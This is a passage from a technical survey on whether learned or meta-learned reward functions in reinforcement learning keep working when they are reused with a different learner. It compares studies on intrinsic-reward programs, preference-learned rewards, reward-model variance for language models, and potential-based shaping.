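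The reward's overall scale affects how much SAC explores, so in the SAC tests on the humanoid and a four-legged walker, the search could adjust the scale along with the weights. Trying several reward scales is therefore especially important when the new learner is SAC.

The study searched for reward weights with both PPO and SAC in three of its four environments, but it didn't train either algorithm on the weights found for the other, which would have tested transfer directly.

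### Moving a program instead of a network

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched for short programs that compute an intrinsic reward. Each program could combine up to seven operations, such as small neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. In the outer loop, they tested about 26,000 programs with PPO agents in an image-based gridworld and scored each program by how many different cells an agent visited.

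The best program has five operations. It trains a small network to predict the agent's last action from the resulting state. The reward is high when the network's predictions for the current and next states differ. Since the network is learning to imitate the agent's policy, this reward depends on the learner at every step. But the network starts afresh in each lifetime, so nothing it learned about one agent carries over to the next. A five-operation program also has little room to store details of PPO's settings, compared with a reward network that has thousands of weights.

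Alet and colleagues tested the 2,000 best programs on LunarLander and Acrobot, a two-link arm. More than 90% of the programs with a clearly good score in the gridworld also did well on these tasks. They then tested the best 16 on two simulated robots, a four-legged ant and a one-legged hopper. The ranges below are the average reward per episode plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Source of the intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
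|---|---|---|
| Constants or random noise | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published methods designed by people | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

PPO was the learning algorithm throughout, so we can't tell from these results whether the programs would work with Q-learning. But the input changed from images to lists of numbers, the robots needed continuous actions, and training grew from 2,500 steps to 500,000. A policy network for images can't process a list of numbers, so part of the learner changed along with the task. A failure would therefore have been hard to explain. The success is more informative because the programs kept working despite all of these changes at once.

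One part of the design deals directly with the length of training. A second program, found in LunarLander, combines the intrinsic reward i with the extrinsic reward r at step t of a lifetime of T steps:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t}$$

When i is small, this is roughly a gradual change from intrinsic reward at the start of training to extrinsic reward at the end. The schedule depends on t/T, the fraction of training completed, so it stretches when a new learner trains for longer. A reward based on the number of steps or episodes would have switched far too early on the robots.

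The same formula weakens the comparison with the baselines. If the intrinsic reward is always zero, the agent receives (t/T)r, which is almost no reward early in training. For the two robots, no baseline agent was trained normally on the extrinsic reward. The search clearly found programs that work better than constants or noise, but we can't tell how much those programs add to ordinary training.

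### The results side by side

More recent work has mostly tested new tasks or new random seeds. Pappalardo and colleagues in 2024 and Metoyer in 2026 each used one PPO configuration both to find their rewards and to test them, so neither fills the gap left by the 2020 experiments. In the table, "kept" and "lost" refer to performance on the extrinsic reward.

| Study and type of reward | Source learner | What changed | Gain kept or lost | Missing control |
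|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2020: network learned by meta-gradient | Actor-critic | Reversed controls or four extra moves | Reward still useful; no scores given | Reward learned with the new actions |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2020: same network | Actor-critic | Algorithm, to Q-learning | Some gain kept; share unknown | Reward learned through Q-learning |
| Booth and colleagues, 2023: four numbers, grid search | Q-learning | Discount | From 39% lost to 22% better, using each setting's top reward | Extrinsic reward in the 1,000-run retests |
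| Booth and colleagues, 2023: four numbers, grid search | Q-learning | Learning rate | 11% and 30% lost, using each setting's top reward | Extrinsic reward in the 1,000-run retests |
| Booth and colleagues, 2023: four numbers, written by experts | Various, chosen by the experts | Algorithm | Rankings mostly unrelated; some rewards fail completely | Large retests of the best reward for each algorithm |
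| Alet and colleagues, 2020: short programs found by search | PPO | Task, inputs, actions and length of training | Better than constants or noise; level with published methods | Ordinary training on the extrinsic reward; another algorithm |
| Dierkes and colleagues, 2024: weights in a hand-designed reward | PPO and SAC | Settings, tuned together with the reward | Best weights often depend on the settings | Swapping the finished rewards between learners |

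## Why a reward can fail for a fresh copy of the same learner

Some learned rewards that trained one agent well fail to train a second copy that differs only in its starting weights. This is the smallest possible change of learner, since the architecture, the algorithm and every setting stay the same.

Most of the evidence comes from reward networks trained on preferences between behaviours, or from rewards that researchers repaired with such feedback. None of these rewards were trained with meta-gradients, so the results don't measure how often meta-learned rewards fail in this way. They do show that a reward can also come to depend on its source learner through the data that learner produced.

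### The agent supplies the data for its own reward

In preference-based reward learning, the agent and its reward develop together. The agent acts for a while, and a labeller then looks at pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A network fits a reward to these choices, the agent trains on the new reward, and the next round begins. If R(σ) is the total learned reward over a clip σ, the usual assumption is that clip 1 wins with probability

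$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)}+e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

A clip that is 2 points ahead should win 88% of the time. The fit depends only on behaviour in the clips, which come from the agent.

If the source learner finds a behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, that behaviour appears in the next clips, and the labeller can mark it down. A later agent that trains on the frozen reward gets no such corrections. It also starts out unskilled, whereas many of the clips may show an agent that is already skilled.

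### A better source learner, a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues measured the effect in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. The extrinsic reward is the robot's speed minus a penalty for large movements. A program used this reward to label the clips, and the researchers used it to score the agents, but the agents never received it.

Every run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the source learner trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it trained for 20,000 steps between labelling rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five fresh agents on each of the ten frozen rewards, with the same algorithm (SAC) and settings.

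The longer a source learner trained, the more extrinsic return it earned, but the worse the fresh agents did. Someone who judged the rewards by the source learner's score would have picked the ones worst for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained on few examples of the transition from bad running to good may overfit to good running and give poor guidance to an agent that can't run yet. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, the clips are concentrated in the region of high extrinsic reward, while those from a 1-million-step run cover the range much better. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the robot needs 500,000 steps to learn to run well, half of the 2,000 comparisons in a 1-million-step run come from before that point, but only about 125 of those in an 8-million-step run do.

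The trend is well supported for this one task, with 50 fresh agents tested per budget. The explanation is less certain. A direct test would be to put early clips back into the 8-million-step dataset, refit the reward and see whether fresh agents recover, but the paper doesn't include one. The fresh agents also weren't quite exact copies of the source learner, because the researchers rescaled the reward differently for the two. This difference was present at every budget, though, so it can't easily explain the trend.

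In a 10×10 gridworld with a reward in one corner, training the source learner for longer did not hurt the performance of fresh agents. The fresh agents did slightly better than their source learners, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the extrinsic reward grew after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that such a small world makes partial failure unlikely, because the source learner either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

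### High rewards where there was no data

A second gridworld, with 20×20 cells, shows more concretely what can go wrong. A wall with a two-cell gap separates an "inside" half from an "outside" half. The extrinsic reward ranges from −1 to +10, and the agent earns it by staying inside. Source learners typically stayed inside, so there were often too few clips from the outside half to determine the reward there. The neural network still output a reward for every cell, and in places it gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell.

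With a single reward network, some of the new agents did much better than their source learners, but almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. When McKinney and colleagues instead averaged an ensemble of five networks, each fitted to a random resample of the comparisons, all the new agents did at least as well as their source learners. The source learners' own scores hardly changed, so anyone looking only at those scores would have missed the ensemble's effect.

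Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes where they have no data. Suppose one network gives an outside cell a reward of 15 and the other four give it 0. The average is 3, so an inside cell with a reward of 10 still ranks higher. If the five errors are independent, the average's typical error is 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's. Networks that share most of their data and their architecture may also make the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

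This experiment is a harder test than a fresh start alone because the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward directly, instead of having the new agents learn by trial and error. A spuriously rewarded cell anywhere in the grid could therefore attract an agent, whereas an ordinary fresh learner might never have explored far enough to find it. So the result is also relevant to switching to a learner that explores or optimises better.

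McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and extrinsic rewards are simple. They don't know whether similar failures that earlier work found in Atari games had the same cause, and they warn that ensembles and shorter training of the source learner may not help at a larger scale. They tested the ensemble only in the gridworld and used single networks for the HalfCheetah rewards.

### Repaired rewards that survived retraining

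Later work found rewards that pass the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to add to a flawed reward written by a person. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current sum, compares its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, which can be mediocre, and adjusts the correction to fit the preferences from these comparisons. Two penalties, which fade over the rounds, keep the correction close to zero where the written reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the penalties favour lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

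The researchers cite McKinney and colleagues' failures as their reason for retraining. They gave the repaired rewards to newly initialised policies in three simulated tasks, with three seeds each:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Fresh policy, usual training length | Fresh policy, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, so cars block a motorway entrance | Near-optimal | Same or better |
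| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Near-optimal | Better |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment above health | Near-optimal | Eventually deteriorates |

The written reward may explain the difference. It assigns a deliberate value to behaviour that no comparison covers, and the penalties discourage the correction from changing values without a reason. The reference policy may also help, because it keeps supplying clips of a different kind of behaviour. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained fresh policies only on rewards from their full method, not on rewards learned from preferences alone, so the test can't separate these reasons. It also doesn't contradict the HalfCheetah result, which concerns rewards that a network learned from scratch.

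In the insulin task, the fresh policy did well when trained for as long as policies had trained during the repair, and got worse only with substantially more training. A policy that keeps optimising may reach behaviour that never came up in a comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. The length of training is therefore one of the settings to pass on with a reward, like the discount.

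### When a reward doesn't separate what a policy does

Even a reward with no ranking errors can fail with a new starting policy, because it may give that policy almost nothing to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for language models. Researchers often train these models by reinforcement learning with a *reward model*, a network that scores the text a language model writes in response to a prompt.

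The argument is easiest to follow for a policy with one logit z_y for each possible output y. Let V be the average reward under the policy π. The policy gradient for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

This is small if the output is rare, or if its reward is close to the average. Adding up the sizes of all these gradients gives the average distance between an output's reward and V, which can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward:

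$$\sum_y \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y}\right| = \sum_y \pi(y)\,|r(y)-V| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]}$$

If the reward gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the objective is nearly flat and learning is slow. This can happen even when the reward ranks every output correctly, because a ranking doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

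Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that starts small also grows slowly, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the extrinsic reward and the reward model's own score.

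The variance depends on the policy, so the same reward can give one policy a large gradient and another a very small one. Suppose a reward gives 1 to a particular good answer and −1 to everything else. If the policy produces that answer with probability p, the variance is 4p(1 − p) and the gradient on the answer's logit is 2p(1 − p). The gradient is 0.42 at p = 0.3 and 0.002 at p = 0.001, about 210 times smaller. A second reward could give 1 only to a different but equally good answer, which only a second policy tends to produce. Each policy would then learn quickly from the reward for the answer it tends to produce and hardly at all from the other reward. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for starting policies that are equally good by the extrinsic reward. The proof assumes exact gradients, tiny learning steps and a separate logit for every output.

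Multiplying the reward by a constant is not a reliable fix. It enlarges the noise in the gradient estimate along with the gradient, and it didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments.

### Where the variance comes from

Razin and colleagues linked this variance to the source learner's data. They trained reward models for Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and varied how many of the training comparisons used its own outputs instead of outputs from an existing dataset. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the variance is roughly the share of a reward's total spread that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The variance was 0.660 when all the comparisons used the model's own outputs and 0.374 when none did.

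They repeated this with a Pythia-1B first fine-tuned on answers from the same dataset, so that its outputs resembled those in the comparisons. The two figures were then 0.755 and 0.746. The result apparently depended on how closely the comparisons resembled what the policy writes.

It is less clear how well the variance predicts the final result. For the larger Pythia-2.8B, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in extrinsic reward after one epoch was 0.83, but this is based on only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately flattened. In four variations with the 1B model, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41. The variance better predicted how fast the reward model's own score rose.

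### Same architecture, different starting weights

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models on four publicly available reward models. Two of the language models, both versions of Llama-3.2-1B, have the same architecture and differ in their weights. The researchers fine-tuned one themselves, and the other is the developer's own "Instruct" version. This makes the pair a close match for the case in question, with one algorithm and two sets of starting weights. The figures are average gains in extrinsic reward over three runs, with a separate reward model standing in for human judgment:

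| Policy being trained | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |

Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for the fine-tuned Llama and the smallest for the Instruct version. The standard deviations across runs are at most 0.014 in the two Llama rows, so the change in order between RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B looks real. It also fits the theory, since RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the higher variance of the two for the fine-tuned model (0.600 against 0.562) and the lower for the Instruct model (0.299 against 0.323).

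Other results fit less well. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three language models but was never the best, because it ranked answers less accurately than the others.

The reversal also didn't appear in every experiment. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average for all three language models of about 3 billion parameters, though the four gains for the Instruct model were too close to tell apart. When the researchers replaced their policy-gradient algorithm, RLOO, with a similar one called GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B fell from first place to last for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, but all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, and the differences were within the noise.

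The differences in the table show that a reward can be more useful to some starting policies than to others. They don't show that a reward was fitted to one of those policies, because none of these reward models was learned through any of the language models listed.

### Errors that one policy never meets

A 2026 follow-up from the same group turns from variance to mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that errors in a reward have almost no effect on training if they concern only outputs that the starting policy is very unlikely to produce. Suppose two rewards differ by at most Δ, and only on a set of outputs Z. Two policies that start with the same weights and train on different rewards stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T, as long as the starting probability of Z is at most

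$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here B is the length of the longest feature vector in a simple softmax policy that makes a single choice. With tiny steps, the training time T is the learning rate times the number of updates. At B = 1, each extra unit of T lowers the permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast, but it does not cover much longer training or another starting policy that makes the faulty outputs likely.

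The same reasoning would explain why mistakes about the outside half of the gridworld did so little harm to McKinney and colleagues' source learners. This reasoning may matter less for language models. Shang and colleagues gave improbable outputs less weight when judging a reward model's accuracy, but this didn't consistently improve their predictions of training results.

Some deviations from the extrinsic reward help, depending on where the policy starts. Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.79. By the gradient formula, the mediocre answer's logit initially rises about 18 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy may settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. Lowering that answer's reward to −1 prevents this. The correction is unnecessary for a policy that already prefers the best answer.

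Shang and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. If the model was already much better at one constraint, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach both. Either reward tended to work when the model started out about equally good at both constraints. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward worked.

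The same study also tested whether policy-aware measures could predict, with little compute, which reward model would suit a given policy. Across 13 reward models and four language models, these measures usually did better than plain accuracy, but their correlation with the gain in extrinsic reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so retraining remains the more dependable test.

### What resetting the policy changes

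Several current methods keep the reward matched to a changing policy. *RLAnything* (2026) trains a reward model on the policy's trajectories while the policy is learning. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) keeps adapting its scoring criteria so that they continue to distinguish between the current policy's outputs. This should help the policy in training, but the final version of the reward suits a trained policy and may give a fresh one nearly uniform scores.

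LIRPG, which meta-learns its reward, has the same weakness in principle because it keeps adjusting the reward to the current policy within a single run. Late in that run, nothing in the outer loop's objective keeps the reward useful to an untrained policy. One network produces the reward for every state, so later updates can also degrade the guidance it gave early on.

The multi-lifetime method of Zheng and colleagues starts every lifetime from random weights. The training data therefore always includes the behaviour of new agents, and the meta-gradient discourages rewards that mislead them. Exhaustive searches like that of Singh and colleagues also select against such rewards, because they score each candidate reward by training new agents on it.

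Resets therefore directly address the failure in HalfCheetah, but only for new learners that resemble the ones in the outer loop. Randomly initialised networks of one architecture tend to behave alike at first, whereas a policy that starts from pretrained weights may behave quite differently from them. The outer loop also optimises the reward only over the length of a lifetime, so a reward trained over 50 episodes could still fail in episode 500, as the repaired reward for insulin dosing did with longer training.

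This comparison is based on how the methods work, not on an experiment. Testing it would require freezing the final rewards from several LIRPG runs and several multi-lifetime runs on the same tasks, then training fresh policies with each reward. If the argument is right, the LIRPG rewards should do worse with fresh policies than with the policies they were trained alongside, and this gap should be much smaller for the multi-lifetime rewards.

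## Choosing between reusing, adjusting and relearning a reward

Someone with a learned reward and a new learner can reuse the reward as it is, keep adjusting it while the new learner trains, or relearn it with a new outer loop. A designer who hasn't learned the reward yet can make it easier to reuse later by restricting its form or training it with several learners.

### Keeping the reward frozen

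Freezing the reward requires only training the new learner and doing a few test runs. It is most promising when the user can undo the differences between the two learners. The user can often give the new learner the old learner's discount and train it for the same length of time. If the learning rates differ, rescaling the reward can help under plain gradient ascent, but not if the learner normalises its advantages.

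A frozen reward can fail badly on a new learner even if it scored well on the source learner, as happened when Booth and colleagues retrained with the runner-up reward in Hungry Thirsty at a lower discount. A simple precaution is to start training on the learned reward and fade it out, so that the new learner finishes on the extrinsic reward alone. This makes sense if the learned reward mainly speeds up early exploration, but if it makes up for a permanent limit in the learner, fading it out removes the benefit. The shallow planners in the worm experiments, for example, need their recency bonus for as long as the food keeps moving.

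### Restricting the reward to a potential

Potential-based shaping limits how much harm a reward can do. The designer keeps the extrinsic reward and adds the bonus F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move, where Φ is the potential. When a learner with the same discount adds up these bonuses over H steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

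The last term depends only on where the agent starts. The other term shrinks towards zero in a long run, and is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. This argument depends on only one property of the learner, its discount.

Bonuses computed from a potential Φ depend on the discount γ, so a user should reuse Φ but recompute the bonuses for each learner. A common hand-written potential is minus the distance to the goal. Suppose the agent is one step away, so Φ = −1, and entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode with Φ = 0. If a user copies bonuses computed at γ = 0.9 to a learner with a discount of 0.99, standing still earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 per step. Standing still forever is then worth 10, while entering the goal is worth only 2. With bonuses recomputed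 at 0.99, standing still forever is worth 1 and entering the goal is still worth 2.

Sorg examined what planning agents lose under the restriction. A planner that looks H steps ahead ignores all later reward. With shaping, its estimate for each plan includes the leftover term γᴴΦ(s_H), which values the state where the plan ends. If Φ equals the optimal value of each state, this term exactly compensates for the later reward that the planner ignores. No other kind of reward can do better for a planner whose only fault is a short horizon.

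Some planners also make mistakes about the steps they do examine. Sparse Sampling, for example, draws a few possible outcomes of each action at random instead of working through them all. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to favour actions whose estimates are too high by chance. A potential can't correct errors along the way, since two plans with the same start, end and length get the same total bonus whatever happens in between. An unrestricted reward can correct such errors, for example by penalising squares next to a danger.

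Sorg used the same gradient method to learn potentials and unrestricted rewards, then compared them in a 5×5 maze with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. One move in five slipped sideways, and the planner sampled two outcomes per action. Averaged over 100 trials, the unrestricted reward earned more at every planning horizon. He then removed the slipping and switched to UCT, a planner that here simulated 100 possible futures and concentrated on the promising ones. Unrestricted rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every horizon tested, whereas potentials helped less at a horizon of 15 than at 5. At a horizon of 5, the learned potential also did better than a potential set to the true optimal values. Even the best potential can therefore depend on the learner.

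Each planner in these mazes used a reward optimised for that planner, which is the setting where an unrestricted reward can help most. The results show how much performance a designer may lose on the source learner by using a potential, but not which kind of reward works better on a different learner.

### A learned potential on a new algorithm

In *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (2021), Zou, Ren and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the potential for a whole family of tasks, aiming for the optimal value function V*. With this potential, as in the earlier corridor example, optimal actions earn an average immediate reward of 0 and no action averages more, so a learner can choose well by comparing immediate rewards. In the ideal case, even a mismatched discount would do no harm, because the expected total could never exceed the 0 that optimal actions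 earn.

Zou and colleagues train a network that estimates a value for the state and an advantage for each action. For each training task, their outer loop makes one Q-learning update, measures the remaining Q-learning error, and changes the shared starting weights to reduce it. Unlike the other outer loops in this report, it never scores a learner trained on the shaped reward. Since the optimal value V* depends on the task and the discount, not on the learner, a potential learned this way should fit its source learner less closely than a reward chosen for that learner's score. The source learner still affects the potential through the data it collects and its estimation errors. In one maze that Zou and colleagues plotted, the learned values fell faster with distance than they should have at a discount of 0.99.

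They froze the potential and trained fresh agents on new tasks, namely balancing poles of different lengths, crossing 8×8 mazes and playing unseen levels of the platform game CoinRun. Over five runs, the agents learned faster with the frozen potential than without shaping in all three domains. In the mazes, it also beat potentials based on the distance to the goal. Random potentials, used as a control, also leave the optimal policies unchanged, but the median return with them was still zero after the same number of updates. Policy invariance alone therefore doesn't make a reward safe to use when training is limited.

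In one experiment, Zou and colleagues also changed the algorithm. They learned the potential with a deep Q-network that pushed the cart in discrete steps, then gave it to DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The DDPG agents started from scratch and reached the maximum return fastest with this potential. Like Zheng and colleagues' test with Q-learning, this is direct evidence that a meta-learned reward can help a different algorithm. It doesn't measure the coupling gap, because the comparison didn't include a potential learned through DDPG. The two algorithms are also similar in that both learn action values from stored experience, and balancing a pole is an easy task.

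Zou and colleagues also compared their potential with a reward meta-learned in the style of Zheng and colleagues. The potential did better when both methods had the same amount of outer training, but the other method caught up when it was given much more. This is evidence that the potential needs less outer training, but it doesn't show that the potential transfers better.

A user can't generally turn an existing unrestricted reward into a potential. But the source run often produces a critic that predicts extrinsic return from the current state. If the learned reward doesn't transfer, the user can try that critic as the potential Φ, which takes little extra work.

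### Adjusting the reward while the new learner trains

The gradient method that Sorg and colleagues introduced in 2010, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), changes a planner's reward during a single lifetime. Let μ(a) be the probability with which the planner chose its last action, and η the reward's parameters. After each step, leaving out a regularisation term that the experiments set to zero, the method makes two updates:

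$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\eta \log \mu(a), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\, r^{ex} z$$

The gradient is the change to the reward that would have made the last action more likely. The vector z accumulates these changes, and β controls how quickly old ones fade. When extrinsic reward arrives, the reward's parameters move in the direction of z. The gradient calculation follows the same search tree as planning, so the extra computation is proportional to the computation already used for planning.

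In a version of the worm world, planners had to look six steps ahead to act optimally without an adjusted reward. Adjusting the reward improved every planner that looked fewer steps ahead. When the reward had a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, planners of all depths approached the best possible return. A compact reward based mainly on recency brought planners close to that return sooner at depths of three to five, but fell short at lower depths.

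The more flexible reward has a disadvantage for reuse. Sorg and colleagues prove that it can make a planner follow any policy, even if the planner's model of the world is wrong. If C(o, a) is the score that the policy needs for action a after observation o, the required reward is

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma\sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_{b} C(o',b)$$

where T is the planner's model. The reward cancels the errors of this particular model, so a planner with a different model would generally compute different scores from it. Adjusting a flexible reward can thus repair performance on the new learner while creating a new dependence on that learner.

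The starting point also matters. In a second experiment, the planners had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. Starting from the extrinsic reward led to such poor exploration that Sorg and colleagues used small random weights instead. The planners then reached optimal behaviour, although learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. None of their experiments started from another agent's reward. A transferred reward might speed up the adjustment, or it might work worse than small random weights, so both are worth trying.

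Adjusting a reward is also harder when the learner is changing for other reasons. Bratman and colleagues tested an outer learner that picked one of 36 rewards for a simulated taxi driver, depending on the situation. This worked when the driver had a correct model from the start, but not when it had to learn one. They suggest that changes in the driver may have misled the outer learner. Another of their methods holds each reward fixed for a while before evaluating it, which gives the inner learner time to respond.

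Zou and colleagues adjust their potential by alternating two steps. The agent updates its action advantages using the shaped reward, then moves the potential towards its latest estimate of the optimal values. This only works if the new task has the same actions as the old ones, because the network has one output per action. If the actions differ, only the frozen potential can be used. The adapting agents learned faster and more steadily than agents that started from meta-learned weights but had no shaping. But the adapting agents also inherited trained action advantages, so their results can't be compared directly with those of fresh agents using the frozen potential.

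*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) provides evidence that adjusting a reward matters more when learners vary. In one set of experiments, learners had to cross a grid of four rooms, and some started with a 50% chance of choosing a bad action at the doorways. A teacher that already knew an optimal policy redesigned the reward to suit each learner's current policy. These adaptive rewards sped up learning more than fixed ones did, and the advantage was larger for the group whose starting policies differed. But an outer loop normally has no access to an optimal policy, so these results don't show how well it could make the same adjustments.

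### Replacing the learner with a simpler one

Adjusting a reward by meta-gradient usually requires differentiating through the learner's own update, and the calculation has to change when the algorithm does. Devidze avoids this with a method called EXPLORS, first published in 2022. To work out how the reward should change, it pretends that the agent is a much simpler *surrogate learner*. The surrogate stores a separate number for every state and action, and makes one plain policy-gradient step based on immediate rewards. After simplification, the reward's parameters change in proportion to

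$$\sum_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big[G^{ex}_t - V^{ex}(s_t)\big]\;\nabla_\eta\Big[r_\eta(s_t,a_t)-\sum_b \pi(b\mid s_t)\,r_\eta(s_t,b)\Big]$$

Here G is the extrinsic return that followed the action, and V is a critic's estimate of the return from that state. The update raises the action's learned reward relative to the average over the available actions if the action turned out better than expected, and lowers it if the action turned out worse. The formula needs only the agent's behaviour and action probabilities, so it applies to agents without a differentiable policy.

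The real learner's step size and network gradients no longer appear in the formula. This may make the reward depend less on that learner, but it also discards information about how the learner would respond. The real learner still determines which states the reward is trained on. Because the surrogate compares only immediate rewards, the formula doesn't prevent a learner that values future rewards from repeating a loop to keep collecting them.

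Devidze tested the method with tabular REINFORCE and Q-learning on a chain of states. The goal at the right-hand end gave a reward of 1, and one version of the chain also had a distracting reward of 0.01 on the left. In both versions and with both algorithms, the full method learned faster than the alternatives over 20 runs. Two further tasks, the four rooms and a corridor where the agent has to pick up a key, used only REINFORCE. Because each agent's reward developed alongside that agent, the results show that one update formula can work with two algorithms, but they don't show that a finished reward can be transferred between them.

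An idealised version of the chain shows why the full method also includes a bonus for rarely visited states. With 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, Devidze's bounds imply that a learner with neither this bonus nor a learned reward needs at least 524,288 steps on average to learn the best policy. Adding only the learned reward leaves that bound unchanged, because the outer loop has nothing to learn from until the agent first reaches the goal. The exploration bonus alone lowers the number to 1,240, and the two together lower it to at most 62. The outer loop also has nothing to learn from when someone adjusts a transferred reward for a new learner that never earns any extrinsic reward.

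### Training the reward with several learners

A designer who expects a reward to serve different learners can include them in the outer loop from the beginning. Zheng and colleagues already average over tasks and starting weights. Extending the average to learners gives

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{L\sim p(L)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\big[\,V_T(L, r_\eta)\,\big]$$

where p(L) is a distribution over learners, p(T) is a distribution over tasks, and V_T is the extrinsic return that learner L reaches on task T. The result is a compromise, as these invented scores show:

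| Reward | Learner A | Learner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Best for B | 52 | 70 | 61 |
| Compromise | 64 | 65 | 64.5 |

The compromise reward has the best average, but A scores 6 points lower than with its own reward, and B scores 5 lower. If nine out of ten future users have learner A, A's own reward has the higher weighted average, at 68.5 against 64.1 for the compromise. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each learner. The scores also need a common scale, or the learner with the largest numbers will dominate the average.

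Singh and colleagues scored each candidate reward at its best settings, which favours rewards that work well with at least one setting. Averaging over the settings instead favours rewards that work across all of them. Neither method shows whether a reward will work with a learner outside the set.

Each outer-loop step takes more compute when training with several learners. A meta-gradient also needs a separate derivation for each update rule, so it is easiest to vary settings within one algorithm, such as the learning rate, discount and network width. A search that uses only scores is simpler when the learners use different algorithms.

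The compromise might reduce performance less if the reward network receives the learner's history. It could then learn to treat fast and slow learners differently, if both appear in training. Another option is to choose the reward that does best after a short adjustment to each learner. Zou and colleagues did this with tasks in place of learners, and it worked better than training one potential on all tasks without considering adaptation. They didn't vary the learner, so whether this helps in reusing a reward between learners is untested.

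Learned update rules are a related case. MetaGenRL (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) and the algorithm that Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 both use the experience of many agents to learn a replacement for part of the agent's learning algorithm. A reward has to work through whatever algorithm the new learner already has, so success with update rules is only indirect evidence about rewards.

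### Relearning, and when it pays

Running a new outer loop with the new learner fits the reward to that learner, but it usually takes the most computation of the three options. Bratman and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging the benefit. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward improves the agent's extrinsic return, regardless of how much computation it took to find. *Strong mitigation* requires an agent that spends part of its computation on improving its reward to beat the best agent that spends the same total on choosing actions.

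One experiment compared a planner that also learned its reward with a conventional planner in a small grid with three corridors. Each corridor had a permanent food source worth 0.01, and a food worth 1 moved between them. The agents planned between 3 and 11 steps ahead. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallower planner that also learned its reward did better. With more time, it was better to use all of it for planning, and a conventional planner with a depth of 11 was already optimal. The exact threshold depends on the hardware and code of 2012, but users today also have the option of putting their computing budget into a stronger learner.

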